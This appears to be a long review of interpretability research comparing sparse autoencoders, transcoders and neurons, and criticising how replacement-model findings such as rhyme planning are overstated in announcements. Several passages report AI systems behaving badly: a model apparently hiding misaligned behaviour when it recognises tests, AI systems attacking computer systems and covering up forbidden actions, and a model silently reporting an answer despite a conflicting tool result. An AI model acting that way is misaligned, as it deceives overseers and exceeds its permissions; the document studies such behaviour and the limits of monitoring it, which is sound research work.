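With 15 million tokens of training, adapting the network closed between 30 and 55 percent of the loss gap for the Gemma Scope SAEs. It worked best on larger models and on sparser SAEs, which had larger initial gaps. On Gemma 2 2B, whose original loss was 2.48, the adapted network reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than the adapted network.

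The effect was most dramatic when Chen and colleagues spliced several SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B at once:

| SAEs spliced in | Loss without adaptation | Loss with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

A loss of 7.83 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 2,500 tokens, and a loss of 2.78 to guessing among about 16. With seven SAEs, adaptation therefore turns a useless model into a working one. Researchers could trace circuits through the adapted model without the error nodes that earlier SAE circuits needed.

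But those circuits would belong to a network with different weights. Corrections made only after the SAE can't restore information that the reconstruction lacks, because the later layers receive nothing else. They can only make better use of what is left. Some of this may be harmless, such as making up for reconstructed vectors that are too short. But suppose the SAE has features for Dallas and cattle ranches but none for Texas. The adapted layers could learn to infer Texas from those two features. The predictions would improve, but a researcher would find a circuit for an inference that the original network never makes.

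With TopK SAEs, Chen and colleagues could also train corrections in the layers before the SAE. Those layers can then learn to encode information in whatever form the SAE preserves, so a feature's meaning may change and no longer match its label. Chen and colleagues also report that most of the improvement came on tokens where the loss was already low, which suggests that adaptation helps less on tokens where the SAE fails badly.

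The adapted network is probably still similar to the original in many ways, since the corrections are small and it is trained to match the original's predictions. But it is another replacement model, and part of the gap has moved from the activations to the weights. A developer could remove that problem by deploying the adapted network with its SAEs in place, so that the explanation describes the system in use, but users would get a somewhat worse model.

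### The case for the network's own units

Neurons have an obvious advantage here. An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons contribute (apart from a constant in some models):

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i^{\text{out}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i^{\text{out}}$ is the fixed vector it adds. The formula has no error term, and its steps are the ones the network itself computes. Researchers gave up this advantage because neurons seemed uninterpretable.

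Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable after all is based partly on preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, which suggested that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

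A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Most current language models have gated neurons, which compute $a = \sigma(g)\,u$ from two weighted sums of the input, $g$ and $u$. The function $\sigma$ is close to zero when $g$ is very negative and close to $g$ when $g$ is large, so a strongly active neuron computes roughly

$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2\big]$$

The activation is positive when the sum of $g$ and $u$ dominates and negative when the difference does. The neuron therefore responds to two input directions, one for each sign, and researchers count it as two units.

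Cammarata also argues that some neurons seem to mix unrelated things because they come to detect neighbouring cases as training proceeds. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the combination was arbitrary.

This account is plausible, but as Cammarata acknowledges, the 90 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. If they define "related" loosely enough, they could count almost any neuron as having one job. Tests of what neurons do inside the network are less open to this objection.

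### A grammar task controlled by about 100 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B using the subject-verb agreement sentences from Marks and colleagues. They argue that earlier comparisons with SAE features were unfair to neurons because researchers had treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as its neurons. Every neuron adds a vector to that output, so each coordinate mixes contributions from all of them. Circuits made of actual neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these coordinates.

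A better way of choosing the neurons removed the remaining difference. The usual method averages many gradients and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron with a single gradient instead:

$$\text{score}(v) = \Delta v\;\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

$\Delta v$ is the change in the neuron's activation between a singular and a plural version of the sentence, and $m$ is the model's preference for one verb form over the other. They calculated the gradient in a linearized version of the network, with attention patterns, normalization and the neurons' gates fixed at their values for that sentence. This version is a kind of local replacement model, but they used it only to select neurons. They then tested the selected neurons in the original network, holding all other neurons at their average activations.

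About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the original preference, and holding only those 200 at their average values removed almost all of it. SAE circuits needed about as many nodes, even though Arora and colleagues allowed them to include error nodes.

The task is simple, a choice between two verb forms in sentences built from templates. The attention heads also ran normally throughout, so the circuit doesn't explain how the model finds the subject. But the result extends beyond grammar. On prompts like the one about Dallas, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by altering those neurons. Anthropic's researchers had used a CLT to find the same two-step mechanism in Haiku. Finding it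 in another model without a transcoder makes it much less likely that the mechanism is an artifact of the CLT.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons are good units, we might expect a transcoder to rediscover them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for rediscovered neurons in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both align with those of a single neuron (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7).

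Such features are common in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, where they make up 5.9 percent of the dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1 percent for the 27-billion-parameter one. They are active so often that they account for 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations in those layers. So a researcher who studies late-layer features in these models is often, in effect, studying neurons. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features are nearly absent.

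The neuron features are also the ones that reappear when training starts from a different random point:

| Dictionary size | Neuron features that reappear | Other features that reappear |
|---|---|---|
| About 32,000 | 7,600 of 8,100 (94%) | 2,200 (9%) |
| About 1 million | 10,500 of 11,500 (91%) | 11,500 (1%) |

The percentages leave little doubt that neuron features are far more stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski go further, saying that only these features have a stable counterpart in the MLP. That seems slightly too strong, because about half of the features that reappear in the largest dictionary are not neuron features. Some of those, though, may have narrowly missed the similarity threshold.

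The transcoder matches the MLP's Jacobian only weakly, and almost all of that match comes from neuron features. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, simply pruning the MLP to its most active neurons matched the Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did. This test favors neurons because the original Jacobian is made of their contributions. A feature that correctly summarized 20 neurons might match it poorly. However, the weights of the other features also stayed closer to their random starting values, which is harder to explain if those features had found real structure.

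Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with a further constraint and got features that were each a combination of a few neurons, while reconstruction got only slightly worse. A researcher could translate each of these features back into parts of the original network, which is impossible when a feature draws a little from thousands of neurons.

### How many neurons can be switched off?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tested how much a model relies on its weakly active neurons. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer is divided into many small MLPs called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In every layer, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the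 loss by 2.9 percent.

This is a small increase in loss for a change to every layer at once. It is equivalent to losing about 44 percent of the training compute if loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, or 25 percent if the exponent is 0.1. OpenAI estimated that using a single SAE in GPT-4 was equivalent to losing about 90 percent. The CLT has a larger error than the pruned model, but it leaves far fewer units to interpret. The CLT for Haiku had an average of 235 active features across all its layers combined, while the pruned model still uses hundreds of neurons per layer.

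*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a follow-up posted online by inneratom-ai (2026), makes the comparison less favourable to neurons. Tigges and colleagues had not pruned the one expert that is active on every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. When all active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 percent of them to stay within the same loss increase.

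The follow-up also applied the 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model has to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary, single-MLP models, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them.

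Nobody can read 286,000 activations for one token, which matters most when trying to explain everything a model does with a piece of text. It may matter much less for a narrow question, since Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain one choice between two verbs.

inneratom-ai raises a separate doubt about mixtures of experts. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them. If these are mostly computer code, a neuron in that expert may look dedicated to one thing because it has little opportunity to respond to anything else. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Some of the apparent order therefore comes from the sorting. This check has yet to be run on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less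 on which token it is.

### Three objections to neurons

The usual objections to studying neurons directly are that they respond to unrelated inputs, that representations seem to change from one layer to the next, and that facts are spread over many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) re-examined all three objections by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them.

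One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes computer security with the Bible if judged by its inputs, but it has a single function if judged by its output. An automatically generated description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

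This answers a narrower question than the one in the original objection. A researcher who sees the "John" neuron active knows what it is adding, but can't tell from that whether the text is about passwords or Gospels. To explain why the model said "John", the researcher still has to trace what activated the neuron on that occasion.

On the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They largely confirmed the observation behind the third objection, since they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact spread across many neurons may still be readable, even if it is hard to remove.

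In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons are also fairly useful in practice. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Using neurons requires no extra training, and when a developer fine-tunes a model, researchers can compare each neuron with its earlier version.

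### Where transcoders still do better

Pruned neurons can beat transcoders on KL divergence after a trained correction, but they remain clearly worse at reconstructing the MLP's output. Transcoders are also much better at representing very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and looked for the single unit that best detected each one. Neurons scored an average of 0.988 out of 1 on the usual measure. But the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases when the unit was a transcoder feature, and in close to none when it was a neuron.

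A neuron can tell texts with a phrase from texts without it and still respond mainly to something else, so the 0.988 is a poor guide to what neurons represent. The same problem weakens another result in favour of neurons, that they matched or beat all eight transcoders tested on 113 more general classification tasks. Mixtures of experts may narrow this difference because they have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, the strongest activation matched the phrase in 20.1 percent of cases.

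Weak activations are another problem for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how distinctive the texts that activate a given unit are. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on texts from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on texts from the whole range. A typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as the neuron it resembles, so the transcoder may be keeping the neuron's clear responses and dropping some of the unclear ones.

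For tracing circuits, whether transcoders do better than neurons depends on the transcoder. With 10 to 100 active units per token, attribution graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons, but graphs built from TopK transcoders didn't.

Even if researchers could read every neuron, they would still have to explain the residual stream. It has no nonlinearity of its own that would single out certain directions as natural units, and the attention layers read from it directly. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to pack extra concepts into almost perpendicular directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because doing so everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers may still need SAEs or something similar for the residual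 stream.

### A gap in a new form

The formula for an MLP layer is exact only when it includes every neuron. Once a researcher keeps a set $S$ of strongly active neurons, the layer's output splits into a part that the explanation covers and a part that it leaves out:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i\in S} a_i(x)\,w_i^{\text{out}} + \sum_{i\notin S} a_i(x)\,w_i^{\text{out}}$$

The second sum is also a reconstruction error, but it is easier to investigate than an SAE's error because it consists of known units. If it matters on some prompt, a researcher can find out which neurons it came from. Researchers lose some of this advantage when they add a trained correction to the pruned output, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did to get their low KL divergence, because the correction is itself a learned approximation.

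The gap is larger when people describe neurons in words. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using a description, a second model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the passages used for comparison were random text, which makes the test fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a passage about Utah would be a harder test, because random text seldom mentions anything close to Colorado.

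Their simulation test is more demanding. They switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then gave the neuron activations that a model had guessed token by token from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage, at most 8 of them repairable, a typical description would repair a little under 6.

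The descriptions therefore miss more than a quarter of what could be restored, even though the test covers only the range in which neurons are strongly active and easiest to describe. The figure also concerns the damage from losing a single neuron. If guesses replaced the activations of thousands of neurons at once, the errors would presumably compound, much as they do when transcoders replace every layer. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, though they found that most have either one role or one that matters far more than the others.

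Neurons and transcoder features both need descriptions, but transcoders also introduce reconstruction error and may use a different mechanism from the original network. Studying neurons directly avoids these two problems, though the descriptions people read are still approximations.

### How research teams have changed their priorities

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had shifted from complete reverse-engineering to practical problems in AI safety. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) give their experience with SAEs as one reason. They spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and judged progress by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. They now consider this a significant mistake, because they could not say how small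 the error had to be or what a lower but non-zero error meant.

Nanda and colleagues learned more from concrete tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. SAEs did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model's hidden goal. Nanda and colleagues say they didn't consider SAEs useless, but gave SAE research a lower priority because its usefulness didn't seem to justify the field's level of investment.

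They also point to a case where a simpler method worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 percent of cases. SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that more ambitious work will succeed, but they prefer problems where they can measure progress now, because advanced AI is plausibly quite near.

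Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey attributes the change partly to what newer models can do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more, and methods that inspect its activations become more urgent. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, and Anthropic's team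 has recently spent much of its effort trying to find out.

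## How do findings about a replacement come to be reported as facts about the network?

Sentences about what Claude was "thinking" usually don't mention the learned model that researchers used to find it. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes is easy to trace because four accounts of that research appeared on 27 March 2025: Anthropic's methods paper, its paper of case studies, its public announcement and a report in *Fortune* magazine.

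### One finding in four texts

In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues mention planning only in passing, as one of several "interesting, validated mechanisms" that their method yielded. They warn that "our replacement model may use different mechanisms from the underlying model", and they call their validation "very coarse". Yet they introduce their first attribution graph, which describes the local replacement model, as an explanation of "the computation the model performs".

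In the case studies, the wording varies within a single paper. After tracing the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues write that "the replacement model does in fact perform" multi-step reasoning, and they rely on interventions to extend the claim to Haiku. They are less careful with the rhyming example, where they write that the graph is "consistent with the model planning potential completions ahead of time". This is cautious, but it already treats Haiku as the planner. In the introduction they drop the caution and write that the model "plans its outputs ahead of time" and identifies possible rhymes before it begins "each line", although they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

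The public version, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), contains the unqualified statement "Claude plans ahead". Its opening summary lists three findings: Claude "sometimes" thinks in a space shared between languages, "on occasion" makes up an argument to agree with the user, and "will plan what it will say many words ahead". Only the planning claim is stated without a limit on how often it happens. Anthropic compares the method to a microscope and does not mention the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues make the same comparison, but they also explain that they study Haiku indirectly. Without that explanation the comparison is misleading, because a microscope shows the specimen itself, whereas a CLT is a trained imitation of part of the network.

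In the *Fortune* article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, Kahn (2025) wrote that Claude finds rhyming words and "then works backward to construct sentences" that end with them. Kahn also extended the findings to "probably most other LLMs", which the research did not test. But Kahn did tell readers, as Anthropic's announcement had not, that the researchers had trained "an entirely different model" and that the result was "only an approximation".

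| Text | Grammatical subject | Wording | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | The method | "yielded interesting, validated mechanisms" | The replacement may work differently; validation is coarse |
| Lindsey and colleagues | The model | "plans its outputs ahead of time" | Indirect method; insight on a quarter of prompts; features found in half the poems |
| Anthropic | Claude | "plans ahead" | Captures a fraction of the computation; tools may create artifacts |
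| Kahn | Claude | "works backward to construct sentences" | Separate model; approximation; attention not captured |

Later writers mostly repeated the strong version of the claim. A commenter on the forum copy of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* wrote that Claude "decides on the word that the line should end with". That goes beyond the evidence, since features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) says the original study "demonstrated" that Haiku plans ahead.

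Specialists also misreport each other's findings. Jacopin credits Hanna and Ameisen (2026) with reproducing rhyme planning in Qwen3 models. But in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, they head their section on couplets with the finding that these models "use little planning". Their evidence that planning grows with model size came from other experiments.

### When part of the result disappears

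Sometimes a retelling leaves out part of the finding. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues concluded that two-step reasoning in Haiku "coexists alongside" a shortcut. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the model only recalls memorized answers, but a reader would conclude from it that Haiku doesn't use the shortcut.

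A finding about faked reasoning changed in a different way. Anthropic gave Claude an easy square root, for which the written steps matched the features inside the model, and the cosine of a large number, for which they didn't. Anthropic wrote that in the cosine case its techniques "reveal no evidence at all of that calculation having occurred". Kahn quotes an Anthropic researcher, Josh Batson, saying almost the same thing, but applies the quote to questions easy enough for the model to answer at once. Even Anthropic's original sentence is easy to over-read, because it describes only what the tools found, and they may have missed a calculation.

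### What "a quarter of the prompts" means

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and add that this is hard to quantify precisely. The announcement omits this figure, which is the most useful one for judging the case studies.

The quarter is the share of prompts for which the researchers found the method's results satisfying, and they chose the prompts themselves. It doesn't mean that the method explains a quarter of what Haiku does. Even on the successful prompts, the published discoveries "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". If the researchers had tried 40 prompts, they would have about ten useful graphs, each explaining a small part of what the model did, and 30 from which they learned little.

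In the announcement, Anthropic kept only the point about partial coverage, saying that the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation" even on short prompts. A reader would picture 40 partial explanations and would not learn that most attempts failed. This omission is probably worse than leaving out the name of the replacement model, because claims about what a model usually does depend heavily on which prompts were selected.

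The case-study paper states near the beginning, where readers are likely to see it, that the replacement model "incompletely and imperfectly captures the original", but it does not quantify the error. The methods paper gives the figure, a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent for Haiku. Anyone who wants to know both how good the approximation was and how often it proved useful has to read two long papers.

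A qualification can be as short as one word. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) described attribution graphs as diagrams that "(partially) reveal the steps a model took internally". The word "partially" weakens the claim considerably, but the sentence still attributes the steps to the original network.

### Turning thoughts into text

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method whose output needs no labelling, because it is already in English. The headline was "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer (AV), receives a single activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$ in a few short paragraphs. The other copy, the reconstructor (AR), gets only the description and has to produce the vector again:

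$$h \;\longrightarrow\; z = \text{AV}(h) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{h} = \text{AR}(z)$$

Training rewards the verbalizer when $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$. Like a replacement model, an NLA is a learned approximation with a reconstruction error, but it isn't a replacement model in the strict sense because it doesn't run in place of any part of the network.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues report that their NLAs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance at one layer of each model, so their text left 20 to 40 percent unexplained. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), does not give this figure and says the method "does speak for itself—literally".

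The way training began also contributes to the impression that the NLAs read thoughts. Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages. They had asked Opus to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each passage. After this training, the NLAs already explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance, and their later explanations kept the style of the summaries.

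A more serious problem is that the reconstruction score doesn't test whether the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a hypothetical explanation that lists apologetic words, such as "sorry", on which a state is active, and adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the listed words. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false one would hardly change the score, as long as the new wording led to a similar vector.

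*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with an experiment. The true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The descriptions therefore contain plenty of information about the activation, but the test barely distinguished a true description from a slightly false one.

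Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the input text from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was weak and noisy. False claims occurred "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) describe false claims as increasing under ordinary reconstruction training, and propose a different training signal to curb them. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks after an early improvement. A better reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that any particular sentence in an explanation is true. Yet according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the score is still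 the main criterion NLA users apply.

### How the NLA researchers checked their findings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew that the explanations could be false, so when they used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they looked for other evidence in each case study. An early version of Opus sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, and they later found such examples.

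In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph provided useful support for this reading, although it also relied on learned features.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also went back to the carrot couplet, this time with Opus. The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote it to be about a mouse, turned both versions into vectors with the reconstructor, and added the difference to Opus's activation at that token. When the added vector was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the line and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time. They acknowledge that the vector might simply have promoted the word "mouse". They write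 in the paper that the explanations "suggest" a plan to end with "rabbit", but Anthropic writes in the announcement that the explanations "show" it.

The paper and the announcement differ most on whether Claude knows it is being tested. To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and counted the response as aware if a grader found signs of awareness in at least one of the explanations. Anthropic announced that on a coding benchmark, NLAs indicate that "Claude is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems". But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a score of 20 percent doesn't show that Claude suspects a test a fifth of the time, and they call the 50-token rule arbitrary.

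A small calculation shows how much the rule matters. If the grader flagged 0.6 percent of explanations, independently of one another, the share of responses with at least one flag would be

$$1-(1-0.006)^{50} \approx 26\%, \qquad 1-(1-0.006)^{100} \approx 45\%$$

with 50 and 100 tokens. Explanations from the same response aren't independent, so the real effect would probably be smaller, but the percentage would still depend on the number of tokens. The comparison between settings is more reliable. The same procedure flagged less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, and the score tended to move as expected when researchers made the tests more realistic or steered Opus towards or away from awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing something else, such as the artificial style of test prompts, might respond in the same way.

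Anthropic says clearly in the announcement that explanations can be wrong and that its researchers try to corroborate findings before fully trusting them. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where people need it least. Researchers can check an explanation of a language switch against the training data, but they may have nothing to check against when the explanation concerns a hidden goal that nobody deliberately planted.

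### Is the shorthand justified?

There is a good case for writing "Claude" and leaving out the replacement model. Anthropic's researchers describe the replacement model's limits at length in their papers, and they tested the most important steps in the original network. When they swapped Texas for California, Haiku itself answered "Sacramento", so Haiku is the right subject for a sentence reporting that result. A paper that used the phrase "features of the replacement model, which we have labelled as relating to Texas" every time would also be almost unreadable.

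The argument about readability is convincing for nouns, but much less so for words like "sometimes" and "partially", which add very little length. It also doesn't justify "rather than regurgitating", which is no shorter than an accurate phrase. The limitations stated in a paper don't help people who read only the announcement. Šekrst and Geld point to news reports claiming that NLAs reveal the actual thoughts of large models, and worry that a regulator who believed this might take the absence of a suspicious explanation as proof of innocence.

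Lindsey and colleagues caution against exaggerating how ready attribution graphs are for safety audits, because the method would very likely miss important computations. They write that finding no problem would be only slight evidence that a model was safe. Shorthand is most dangerous in these audits, where "the graphs showed no hidden goal" can become "Claude has no hidden goal", a claim that requires far more evidence.

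Researchers can overstate negative results in the same way. In an earlier version of the rhyme study, Jacopin reported that small models improvise their rhymes. Reviewers objected that a search using particular features could fail to recover a plan but could not show that there was none. Jacopin now writes "not recovered" instead of "refuted".

### One claim at four strengths

The rhyme finding can be worded in at least four ways, and each needs different evidence:

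| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Features labelled "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. | The CLT's readings of Haiku's activations, support for the labels, and readings at other tokens for comparison |
| In the replacement model's graph, these features lead to "rabbit" at the end of the line. | The graph, the share of influence from error nodes, and how much the researchers pruned |
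| Changing these features at the line break changed the last word that Haiku wrote. | An intervention in the original network, with its strength, the result without it, and a control with other features |
| Haiku generally chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. | A random sample of poems, including those where researchers found no plan, and preferably a second method |

Even the weakest claim needs a comparison with other tokens. In small open models, Jacopin counted the active features that pointed to the coming rhyme. In Llama 3.2 1B, they made up 1.02 percent of active features at line breaks and 2.06 percent at mid-line tokens, so finding a few at line breaks would not have shown anything specific to line breaks.

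*Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that researchers can read at a position from information that the model uses there. It counts information as used only if replacing the model's internal state with one from a poem with a different rhyme moves the output towards that rhyme. This test needs no transcoder, so an unfaithful replacement model can't distort it.

For Haiku, the evidence for the third claim is good, though Jacopin notes that Lindsey and colleagues give no number for the strength of their steering. The evidence for the fourth is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases, though one of their printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". This shows that Haiku will often follow a plan it is given. The best figure for how often it makes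 its own plan is the half of poems in which they found planned words, though the CLT may have missed others.

The claim that language models in general plan their rhymes is stronger still. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports examples in which steering the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at the line break, without a transcoder, changed the rhyme from "trick" or "stick" to "core". But Jacopin's results in smaller models were negative and Qwen3 showed weak planning, so whether a model plans its rhymes seems to depend on the model.

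### What an announcement should disclose

Most of what a reader needs would fit in a short paragraph or a box:

- **What the researchers examined.** For Haiku, this was a CLT standing in for the MLP layers, with a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent and no account of how the attention patterns arose.
- **How many prompts they tried, and how many gave a useful result.** Lindsey and colleagues put this at about a quarter.
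- **Which claims they tested in the original network.** The strength of the intervention, the result without it and the result with random features all belong here.
- **How often the finding held.** In the rhyme study, they found planned words in about half of the poems.
- **For explanations written by a model, how many checkable statements were false.** Readers should also learn which findings a different method confirmed.
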